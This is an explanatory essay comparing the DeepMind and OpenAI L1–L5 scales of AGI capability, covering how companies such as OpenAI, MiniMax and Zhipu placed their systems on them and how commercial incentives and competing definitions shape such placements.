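# The L1 to L5 levels of AGI capability and where current systems sit on them

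## The two five-level scales

People in the AI industry use the levels L1 to L5 to describe how far a system has come toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no generally accepted definition, but it roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Two different scales use these numbers. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the first in November 2023. It ranks systems by comparison with people, from "Emerging" up to "Superhuman". OpenAI introduced the second in July 2024, with the levels chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations.

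The same level number means different things on the two scales. A system at OpenAI's Level 2 solves problems about as well as a person with a doctorate, while one at DeepMind's Level 2 does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, which is a much broader requirement. Someone who puts today's systems at "an early L2 stage" may mean either scale.

### From a yes-or-no question to grades

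Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term AGI in 2001 without knowing that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). People have never agreed on what it means. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who introduced the DeepMind scale in *Levels of AGI*, wrote that if you asked 100 AI experts what they mean by the term, you would likely get 100 related but different definitions.

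"Levels of AGI" reviews nine definitions of AGI. They differ so much that two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. For example, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGIs because they could discuss and do such a wide range of things. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", and no chatbot of 2023 came near that.

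Grades take some of the heat out of this. On the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed, the Agüera y Arcas and Norvig definition falls at Level 1, Legg's (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can) at Level 2, and OpenAI's charter definition at Level 4. The disagreement about the word remains, but it no longer prevents anyone from describing the system. Grades also suit something that arrives by degrees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", a remark quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

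The DeepMind scale was modeled on a classification of driving automation that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, issued in 2014 and last revised in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, describes its six levels, from 0 to 5, in plain language in *Levels of Automation*. Up to Level 2, the person drives and monitors, with help that increases from momentary warnings to continuous control of both steering and speed. At Level 3, the system drives, but the person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within limited service areas, and at Level 5, it can drive without one on all roads and in all conditions. Morris and colleagues hoped their levels would give engineers and policymakers a common language for AI, as the SAE levels had for vehicles.

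The AI scales are only loosely comparable to SAE's levels of driving automation. SAE defines its levels by the roles of the human and the system in a single task, driving. The system's design determines those roles, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still counts as the driver. The level therefore doesn't measure skill. It applies to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. The AI scales borrowed the numbering and the idea of stages from SAE, but they don't refer to a single task, and nobody can determine a system's level from its design.

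### The OpenAI scale

OpenAI showed its levels to employees at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024. Bloomberg made them public two days later in *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), which the Indian broadcaster NDTV republished in full under the same headline. A company spokesperson confirmed the meeting and said that OpenAI planned to share the levels with investors and others outside the company. Bloomberg also reproduced an internal document with one line for each level, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeats those lines. The document and the story's description differ in places, so the table gives both.

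| OpenAI level | Name | Line in the document (Axios) | Description in the story (NDTV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people, as products of 2024 did |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving on a par with a person who has a doctorate-level education and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
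| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

Executives told the staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2. According to an unnamed person who knew of the discussion, they also used the meeting to demonstrate a research project with GPT-4, then the company's main model, and thought the project showed new skills close to human reasoning. NDTV also describes the scale as a work in progress. Senior leaders had put it together, planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board, and might still adjust it.

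The differences between the two columns matter because anyone who wants to announce that a system has reached Level 3 or Level 4 can do so much sooner by choosing the shorter wording. A chatbot that can book a restaurant table takes actions, but it is far from working unattended for days. A program that helps a chemist search the literature aids in invention, yet it has not come up with an innovation.

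Even the fuller wording leaves several details unspecified. Level 2 is the only level that compares the system with an individual person, but the description does not specify the subject of the person's doctorate or what makes a problem "basic". It rules out tools for the person but does not specify whether the system may use them. At Level 3, "several days" seems to refer to how long the system keeps working. Under that reading, a system that finished a week of a person's work in an hour would not qualify, though most people would consider it the stronger agent.

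OpenAI's scale, which it let reporters publish, lists five kinds of ability: talking, reasoning, acting, inventing and running an organization. It includes no test tasks or required success rates. Axios remarked that AI companies might only be replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" could prove as hard to specify as AGI itself. That criticism seems fair, at least of the list as it stood in 2024.

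AGI is also missing from the list, although the company's stated purpose is to build it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI arrives at Level 4, Level 5 or a future Level 6, and where superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would go. She suspected that the vagueness was useful. Under OpenAI's structure at the time, its board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licenses covered only technology from before that point, so the word had commercial consequences that "Level 4" did not. Her account of the motive is a guess, but OpenAI's levels can't be used to say whether a system is AGI without a definition from another source.

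### The DeepMind scale

The DeepMind researchers started by comparing systems with people. Their scale has two axes, performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). The table follows the current version of the paper, retitled *Position* (2023), but keeps the first version's name for Level 4, "Virtuoso". The examples are the researchers' own, from 2023.

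| DeepMind level | Name | Human comparison | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
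| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

DeepMind has since renamed Level 4 "Exceptional" without changing its threshold. DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* tries to forecast when "Exceptional AGI" will arrive.

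A system's percentile is the share of people with the relevant skill whom it outperforms. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. At Level 1, the comparison is instead with an unskilled person, so the step from Level 1 to Level 2 is large. A program that did accounts better than 40% of working accountants would be far ahead of anyone without the training but would still miss the threshold for Competent.

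"Levels of AGI" does not always follow its own rule. It rates DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as Expert because the model's pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people are not skilled illustrators, and the 90th percentile of illustrators is a much higher bar. The paper does call its examples approximate, but other people who use the scale, such as conference speakers, can also switch comparison groups by mistake.

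The generality axis has two categories, narrow and general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Levels of AGI* requires that range to include metacognitive tasks, which involve a system managing its own abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system can reach any general level without a robot body. It also doesn't have to be deployed, because the levels measure what it can do, regardless of whether law or custom would allow it.

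"Level 5" alone is ambiguous even within the DeepMind scale, because the scale rates narrow and general systems separately. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, was already a Level 5 narrow system in 2023 because it did that one job better than the world's top scientists. A Level 5 general system would be artificial superintelligence. A fully self-driving car, at the top of the driving scale, would probably be a Level 4 or 5 narrow system on the DeepMind scale.

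A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, so stronger results on a few tasks do not raise it. As of September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of the time Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them Level 1 overall. They recommended that developers publish each model's levels across different tasks instead of a single grade, but people who quote levels in talks tend not to follow this advice.

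Morris and colleagues define the levels by percentile but say they propose no benchmark for measuring them. They leave open which tasks count and how many a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably short of 100%. Scientific American also pointed out the missing tasks and human baselines, and Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was still "an active area of research". In DeepMind's March 2026 follow-up, Burnell and colleagues called the levels a first step and proposed comparing systems with a sample of people across ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The DeepMind scale is better specified than OpenAI's because it is clear what kind of evidence would settle a placement. That evidence did not exist in 2023, so the placements were the informed judgment of eight researchers.

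### Autonomy as a separate matter

Axios noted in 2024 that neither company's five levels mention AI acting on its own initiative. That is true of DeepMind's performance levels, but the same paper has a separate scale for autonomy, also numbered from 0 to 5. At autonomy Level 0, the person does everything. At Level 1, the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, like a grammar checker. At Level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, like a language model summarizing a stack of documents. At Level 3, the AI and the person collaborate as equals. At Level 4, "Expert", the AI leads and the person gives guidance, and at Level 5, "Agent", the AI is fully autonomous. The labels can be confusing because "Expert" is Level 3 for performance but Level 4 for autonomy.

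Morris and colleagues put capability and autonomy on separate scales because they regard autonomy as a choice. Greater capability "unlocks" more independent ways of working, but the people who deploy a system may prefer to give it less independence than it could handle. In their example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a learner or an examiner will want one that does not. They thought full autonomy would probably become workable only with general systems at DeepMind Level 4 or 5.

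The two scales differ in substance as well as wording on acting for a user. OpenAI treats it as an ability and places it at Level 3, below invention. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" treats it as an arrangement between people and a machine, and places its full form at the top of a separate scale. An agent that works for days under a person's instructions could satisfy OpenAI Level 3 while its general performance stayed at DeepMind Level 1 or 2.

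Neither scale measures whether a system would start anything unprompted. Presgraves (2026), an independent researcher, raises this objection to the DeepMind autonomy levels in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, arguing that they describe how people choose to deploy a system. On OpenAI's list, a Level 5 system could still be a tool that waits for orders. Presgraves offers a separate scale from 0 to 5 to measure unprompted action, so a "Level 3" cited without its source may not refer to OpenAI's or DeepMind's scale.

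### Do OpenAI's upper levels already describe superintelligence?

Four days after Bloomberg's story, David Manheim raised two objections on the forum LessWrong in *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's "Human Level" Superintelligence Hierarchy* (Davidmanheim, 2024). One concerns the label "human-level". Manheim uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. Bostrom distinguishes a mind like ours that runs faster, a mind of much higher quality, and a large number of lesser minds that achieve more together. Manheim argues that OpenAI's list includes all three. Even at Level 2, a reasoner with a doctorate's skill at machine speed is arguably the fast kind. An AI that produces innovations people have not would potentially be of higher quality, and an AI that replaces a whole organization would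 be the collective kind.

As a point about definitions, this is too strong. Bostrom's fast superintelligence is an entire human mind sped up, whereas OpenAI Level 2 covers only a "basic" form of one ability. Invention does not require a mind beyond the human range either, since an engineer can patent a better valve without being a genius. The word "organization" also covers something as ordinary as a grocery store. Morris and colleagues offer some indirect support, since they place OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, AI that outperforms people at most paid work, at DeepMind Level 4 rather than the superhuman Level 5.

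Manheim anticipated part of this reply, and allows that OpenAI may have meant systems only as capable as people or their organizations. The worry also has some merit that the reply doesn't address, because software can be copied and run around the clock. If one copy does the work of one decent researcher, ten thousand copies may outproduce any research institute, even though no single copy is remarkable. OpenAI Level 4 is therefore not superintelligence by definition, but the distance between them could be short. How short depends on cost and speed, which can't be settled by how the levels are worded.

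Manheim's other objection, which is harder to answer, is to the order of OpenAI's levels. Many people hold jobs that require days of independent work but could not solve doctorate-level problems, so it is unclear why reasoning should come before acting. It is also unclear why invention should come before organization, since many organizations, such as taxi companies and factories, employ nobody with a doctorate. Manheim concluded that OpenAI had listed distinct applications and called them levels, and he suspected the reason was marketing. The DeepMind levels avoid this problem because a system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults at a task also outperforms 50% of them. Reaching one of OpenAI's levels does not imply meeting the ones below it. AlphaFold, for example, aids in scientific discovery, which is at least close to the short wording of Level 4, but it cannot hold a conversation,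 which is Level 1.

The order of the levels was at best a forecast. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders expected general-purpose systems to gain these abilities in roughly this sequence, and they may have been right. But we can't use a forecast of the sequence to infer that a system at a higher level has also reached the lower ones. Evidence that a system acts competently for a user over several days supports OpenAI Level 3, but Level 2 still needs separate evidence.

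## Finding out which scale and date a claim uses

Searches found no named speaker or date for the remark that AI systems are "at an early L2 stage". It still has only a few possible meanings, because not many scales have a Level 2. People in the industry have also publicly placed AI systems on these scales often enough to show roughly when each placement was a common view.

### What "an early L2 stage" could mean

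The speaker's other words usually identify the scale. Someone who talks about reasoners, agents or innovators is using OpenAI's scale, and someone who talks about percentiles or "Competent" systems is using DeepMind's. The two scales differ most at the top. Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's Level 5, AI doing the work of an organization, is not on DeepMind's list. A speaker whose highest level is an AI running a company is almost certainly using OpenAI's scale.

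The letter L is a weaker clue to which scale a claim uses. Both original scales use the full word "Level". Car makers write L2 and L3 for driving automation, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language, video and audio models, relabeled OpenAI's levels L1 to L5 when it reproduced them for investors. A claim that uses "L2" may therefore come from someone in industry, where OpenAI's list is the usual source.

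On the OpenAI scale, the remark is modest. It means that systems can reason at a doctorate level, which OpenAI's executives thought was close in July 2024. Its main implication is that systems have not reached Level 3, where they could act for a user over several days.

On the DeepMind scale, "early L2" means that a general system matches the median skilled adult at most non-physical work, from bookkeeping to translation. Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition of AGI at this level. A listener who has this scale in mind could reasonably conclude that AGI has just arrived, while one thinking of OpenAI's scale would conclude that even agents are still to come.

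Different evidence would refute each reading. If an agent dependably finished several days' work for its user, the OpenAI reading would look out of date, because systems would have moved past Level 2. The same agent would barely affect the DeepMind reading. Refuting that reading would require showing that systems still trail the median skilled adult on a large share of tasks, and excellent work in one field would not rebut such evidence.

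OpenAI has also drafted a different set of levels in an unpublished paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". WIRED reported on it in June 2025, describing a version from September 2024. A Level 1 system uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. A Level 2 system can do more sophisticated tasks, including some that might take a trained expert an hour. These levels are closer to the DeepMind scale than to OpenAI's chatbots and reasoners, since they compare a system's performance on many tasks with that of people at a stated skill level. Someone who had read the draft could therefore accurately cite OpenAI's "L2" without meaning a reasoner.

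Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops language models, also has its own scale. In a talk roughly two years after ChatGPT's launch, it presented stages that begin like OpenAI's, with language, complex problem-solving and tool use, but its fourth stage is self-learning, while OpenAI's is invention. So a Zhipu executive who says "L2" means much the same as OpenAI does, but "L4" refers to a different ability. A system could keep learning from experience without inventing anything, or produce a new proof without being able to learn after its training ends.

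Zhipu doesn't always use stages. In a summary of its business for investors in Hong Kong, it sorted its models by three human faculties: deep thinking, cognition and tool use. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, says in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that AGI has never had a fully authoritative definition and that Zhipu has its own. He thinks people will very likely achieve AGI as long as they define the goal sensibly. Readers therefore need Zhipu's definition to interpret its statements about progress toward AGI.

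The table sets out what the remark would assert on each of these scales.

| Scale | What Level 2 requires | What "early L2" would assert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Doctorate-level solving of basic problems | Systems reason well but cannot yet act for a user for days |
| OpenAI's unpublished paper, September 2024 | More sophisticated tasks, some of which might take a trained expert an hour | Systems have begun to finish hour-long jobs on request |
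| DeepMind, performance | At least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | AGI in Legg's sense has only just arrived |
| DeepMind, autonomy | A consultant that does substantial work when asked | People have begun to hand such work to AI |
| Zhipu | Solving complex problems | Much the same as on OpenAI's list |

"Early" is the speaker's own addition, since neither main scale divides a level into parts. It may mean that systems reached the level recently or that they barely meet it. The second meaning makes good sense on the DeepMind scale, where Level 2 runs from the 50th percentile to the 90th, so a system at the 55th is near the bottom. OpenAI's Level 2 has no such range. There, "early" probably means that systems reason well on some problems and badly on others. That was a fair description of the first reasoning models, but it provides no way to tell when the early stage ends.

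The scale indicates roughly when the claim was made. If the speaker was using OpenAI's list, the remark most likely dates from between autumn 2024, when OpenAI said it had reached Level 2, and the end of 2025, when at least one company was telling investors that models were at the threshold of Level 3. Someone who makes the remark in December 2026 disagrees with much of the industry about agents, has the DeepMind scale in mind, or is using an old slide.

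### The record of placements

These are the placements that bear on the remark. They all come from people at companies that build AI systems.

| Date | Who made the placement | Placement | Levels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Morris and colleagues | Leading chatbots at Level 1 | DeepMind's |
| July 2024 | OpenAI executives | The company at Level 1, close to Level 2 | OpenAI's |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's unpublished paper | Many OpenAI models at Level 1, some nearing Level 2 | The paper's own |
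| Autumn 2024 | Sam Altman | OpenAI at Level 2 with its model o1 | OpenAI's |
| Late 2024 | Zhipu | Language largely solved, complex problem-solving emerging with o1, first products that use tools | Zhipu's own |
| December 2025 | MiniMax, applying to list its shares | Current models at the threshold of Level 3 | OpenAI's |
| March 2026 | MiniMax, to shareholders | Level 3 common across the industry | OpenAI's, unattributed |
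| About April 2026 | A MiniMax vice president | Models quickly approaching Level 3 in many fields | OpenAI's, unattributed |

In July 2024 it was still uncertain whether such systems would reach Level 2. Axios reported that skeptics expected large language models to stall before reaching human-level reasoning, because they would need more energy, data and money than the companies could provide. "On the cusp" of Level 2 was therefore partly a prediction. OpenAI's executives could point to a research project that supported it, but not to a product.

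In its coverage of that meeting, The Decoder also equated OpenAI Level 5 with AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, though OpenAI's list does not. A reader who learned the levels from that article would take "L2" to mean three steps short of AGI, a distance OpenAI never stated.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and Altman said publicly that autumn that it had brought the company to Level 2. The unpublished paper, from the same month, put many of the company's models at Level 1 and only some of them near Level 2. Both statements can be true, because the paper's Level 2 requires hour-long expert tasks of many kinds, while Altman's requires reasoning. A level number therefore conveys little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from.

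MiniMax's placements are the most detailed and the hardest to reconcile. The December 2025 statement appeared in an overview of the AI industry for prospective investors, which drew on a report by a consultancy that MiniMax had hired. The overview also included the short wording of OpenAI's five levels, in which Level 3 is "AI that can take actions". By that wording, models had crossed the threshold long before, since the same overview dates GPT-4's use of browsers and other tools to 2023 and describes a system that runs its own code. The word "threshold" must have reflected a stricter, unstated idea of an agent, perhaps the virtual co-workers that the overview describes as an emerging use.

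On MiniMax's March 2, 2026 earnings call, management called L3 "the industry's common level today", according to Dolphin Research's translated transcript, *MiniMax (Trans)* (2026). Management said that L4 implies innovation, such as a single researcher carrying out experiments from papers or solving tough engineering problems. It said that L5 means coordinating several people or agents to deliver something like a leading AI model, including all the algorithm design, training and operations.

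The L4 example is more lenient than it looks, because carrying out an experiment that someone else has described in a paper doesn't require a new idea. It does take skill, and in a laboratory it may take weeks. But reproducing a published result would not count under the fuller wording of OpenAI Level 4, which is AI that comes up with new innovations. Solving a hard engineering problem might count if the solution was new. If MiniMax later announces that a model has reached L4, it will matter which half of the example the model has satisfied.

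Listeners could also mistake a forecast on that call for a claim about current systems. Chief executive Yan Junjie said that AI for coding would develop from a tool into a colleague-level collaborator and could even reach L4 to L5 intelligence, Yicai Global (2026) reported the next day. In Dolphin Research's version, L4 to L5 is a target for 2026, and management thought the leap to coworker-level collaboration was very likely within the year. Management also admitted that the best current models still failed in many areas of the company's own work. Nobody on the call put a present system at L4, but a headline such as "MiniMax sees L4–L5 coding AI" could easily suggest otherwise. The transcript also lists "M3 and L3" as work due in the first half of the year, but L3 there seems to be a model's name, not the level for agents.

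Vice president Mars Xue gave a different history at the 2026 Shanghai Forum, a conference at Fudan University. According to an edited transcript that Xue did not review (Xue, 2026), ChatGPT was the first L1 product, the industry entered L2 in 2025 when models began to reason, and models were now "quickly approaching L3" in many fields. Xue said that even coding was only "getting very close" to L3.

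The talk took place in about April 2026, because Xue mentions a meeting "last month during GTC", a conference that the chipmaker Nvidia holds in March. The forum posted the transcript on July 7, and using that date would make this the latest placement in the table by a wide margin. New models appear every few months, so a placement can go out of date in three months. References to a conference or product launch often date a claim more accurately than the posting date.

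With the date corrected, MiniMax's statements put models at the threshold of L3 in December, L3 as the industry's common level at the start of March, and models still approaching L3 in April. Models did not get worse in the spring, so the speakers were probably using different requirements for L3. Xue described an L3 system as one that plans before it starts and delivers the final result "just like a human", a demanding standard that a model might meet in few fields. Management did not define L3 on the call. Xue's account also seems inconsistent, because he puts coding just short of L3 but says that models already help to develop their successors, which he gives as the first thing an L4 model would do.

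Xue presented the levels as something MiniMax had foreseen from its founding in early 2022 and did not credit OpenAI, although his L3, L4 and L5 (agents, innovation and running an organization) match OpenAI's. MiniMax defines AGI differently, as an agent that can pass a generalized Turing test, meaning that people would take it for a person in images, video and sound as well as text. Identifying a scale by the content of its levels is safer than relying on the attribution, which in this case would have led a listener to conclude that MiniMax had a separate scale.

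Speakers also differ in what they assign a level to. In July 2024, OpenAI's executives rated their own company, while the unpublished paper rated individual models. MiniMax rated the whole industry twice, and Xue rated each field separately. Claims about the best coding system and the typical system across office work can differ by a level and both be right. None of these companies published the tasks and success rates behind the level it gave, so the table shows what people in the industry were willing to say more reliably than it shows what their systems could do.

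### What a placement can be worth

Companies that place AI on a scale are often raising money at the same time. Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, becoming the world's first developer of large language models to go public. The offering grossed more than HK$4.3 billion (about $552 million), and local investors applied for over a thousand times the shares available to them, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on research and development. Caixin Global (2026) reported that by June Zhipu was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) on Shanghai's STAR Market, and that MiniMax was exploring a listing there.

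Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025, more than double the year before, and an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan, over four times its revenue. A company in that position depends on investors who believe that much more capable systems are coming and that customers will pay for them. A scale with named levels is a convenient way to make that case, because it presents an open research question as a series of steps with the next one already defined.

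The most useful placement for such a company is probably in the middle of the scale. Investors would ask where the profits were if AI had already reached Level 5, and they would doubt the technology if it were stuck at Level 1. A company that puts the industry at Level 3, with Level 4 in sight for its best product, can argue that the products work now and that most of the growth is still to come. MiniMax's statements fit this pattern. They also carry little risk for the company, because a placement of "the industry" relies on the achievements of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Xue named as the leaders, and doesn't commit MiniMax to any result of its own.

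The placements could still be right. MiniMax's staff use these systems daily and may know better than outsiders how far they can be trusted, and their view that agents were becoming useful in early 2026 was not unusual. A company's stake in the answer is a reason to ask for the evidence behind its placement, but not a reason to assume a lower level.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, used to provide that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so money depended directly on the term. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) uses the companies' own announcements to trace the clause back to July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them.

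The charter's definition of AGI was little help in applying the clause, since it doesn't specify who would count the economically valuable work or how. The companies later agreed on a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. This test is unrelated to either five-level scale. A sufficiently popular chatbot might pass it, even though a brilliant scientific system with no commercial use would fail.

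In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, including the right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. On February 27, 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the verification process were unchanged.

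Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft appear to have dropped the clause. Under terms that OpenAI announced on April 27, 2026, Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. OpenAI did not say so directly in the announcement, but the phrase has no other obvious purpose.

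The date of an OpenAI statement about AGI therefore affects how to read it. Before April 27, 2026, declaring AGI could have released the company from obligations worth billions of dollars, and Microsoft had a strong incentive to dispute the declaration. Some of WIRED's sources in 2025 thought the unpublished paper on five levels might make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, presumably because a graded scale leaves less room for a sudden announcement that the company has reached it. As far as the contract's published terms show, the levels never triggered anything in it, so executives could talk about "Level 2" or "Level 3" more freely than about "AGI".

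### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it was not unreasonable to think we are now in the AGI era, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." In a later interview he said more directly, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, then said "AGI has arrived." Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run such models, so Huang also had a commercial interest in the idea.

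A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a group of AGI researchers, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It added that no generally accepted test exists. The two men could still have chosen one of the many that researchers have proposed, and the society compared Astra with a long list of these, including the DeepMind scale. Nobody had yet tested Astra directly for some of the abilities on the list.

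The launch-day wording was looser than the headlines. In the newsletter *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), education writer Bauschard interprets Brockman's statement as a prediction about how people would look back on 2026, much as they date the smartphone era from the first smartphone, even though it lacked most of what later phones could do. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI", partly because the public evidence did not show that Astra was superior at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's charter. "I do think we're there" is harder to interpret as a remark about eras, but it is still a personal opinion, and OpenAI as a company did not declare AGI.

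The two statements are ambiguous because definitions of AGI range from DeepMind Level 1, which chatbots had reached by 2023, to at least Level 4. Gubrud's 1997 definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, calls for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. "AGI has arrived" could mean that systems meet any of these definitions. Someone who replies that systems are only at "an early L2 stage" may be agreeing without realizing it, if both speakers are using Legg's definition and the DeepMind scale.

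The meaning of AGI has also changed since Gubrud used the term. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, Musser traces how people came to conflate generality with superhuman skill. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. Other researchers had requirements that neither five-level scale includes. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thought a truly intelligent system should learn better than people do from much less reading. On either scale, a system's level depends on what it can do, regardless of how much text and computing power it needed. Bach could therefore agree that Astra ranks high and still deny that it was AGI.

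It also matters which system a speaker has in mind. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The AGI Society observed that the proof came from a more capable, unreleased model that OpenAI uses internally, and that Astra helped to formalize and check it. The proof was still open to independent scrutiny. If it holds, it is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of Astra's level. The same caution applies to any claim about "current systems" from a company that holds back its strongest models, since the speaker may know of abilities that the audience cannot test.

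Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, handled the question better two months later in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He first stated the definition he would use, an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. He listed what this leaves out, including physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. He then considered whether Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that day, met the definition, and answered "almost". He wrote that it fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer mainly because of simple errors.

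Mollick gave a definition, so his verdict can be placed on the DeepMind scale. His standard, "most human experts at most intellectual tasks", resembles Level 2, but it uses a somewhat stronger comparison group, since experts are the more capable skilled adults, and a somewhat narrower set of tasks. A system that almost meets his standard could be just below DeepMind Level 2 or just above it. Someone who said "early L2" on that scale in November 2026 would therefore have been close to Mollick's view. On OpenAI's scale, the same claim was by then about a year behind what MiniMax had told its investors.

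## Turning uneven results into one level

Current systems are much better at some tasks than at others, so giving a system a single level requires deciding what exactly is being rated, which tasks to test it on and which people to compare it with, whether to count its best work or its usual work, and how to combine the results. Two people who agree on the scale and the date of a claim can still give the same system different levels because they made different choices. People who quote levels in talks rarely state any of these choices.

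### What gets the level

A name like "GPT-6 Astra" can refer to a trained model alone or to the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Mollick wrote in *The Overhang* (September 2026) that Astra and Fable 5.1, an earlier model in Anthropic's Fable line, could "reliably do weeks worth of human work when properly guided and harnessed". He is therefore rating the model together with a person's guidance and a set of tools. In one of his examples, Fable 5.1 reconstructed the writer Umberto Eco's library in 3D. Without a floor plan, it used a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues to place about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots. A model without tools could not have processed that material and built the reconstruction, so the credit belongs to both the model and its harness.

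An interface can also hide ability. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work, and skilled prompt writers were selling theirs. The researchers want levels to reflect a system's potential, but they also want benchmarks to approximate deployed performance "rather than idealized performance". These aims are compatible if "potential" only means that a system can be rated before it is released. Neither aim specifies how much expert help a tester may give the system.

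A team of agents may do better than one agent just because it uses more computing power. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes a way to separate this effect from the benefit of teamwork. Testers fix the total budget for each task, run the task with one agent and then with several, and measure how much of the single agent's shortfall the team makes up. If one agent scores 0.6 out of 1 and the best team scores 0.8, the team has made up half the shortfall. Chojecki then deducts points for teams that deadlock, go in circles or spend too much of their effort on messages. Testing for OpenAI Level 5, AI that does the work of an organization, will probably require a similar method, since the natural candidate for that level is a team of agents.

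The widest unit to rate is everything a company has, including its internal models. The Navier–Stokes proof counts as evidence for that rating, but it is weak evidence about Astra. Outsiders can't repeat the tests behind a company-wide rating. For most purposes the best unit is a released model with the harness its users normally get, because other people can check the result.

### Which tasks and which people

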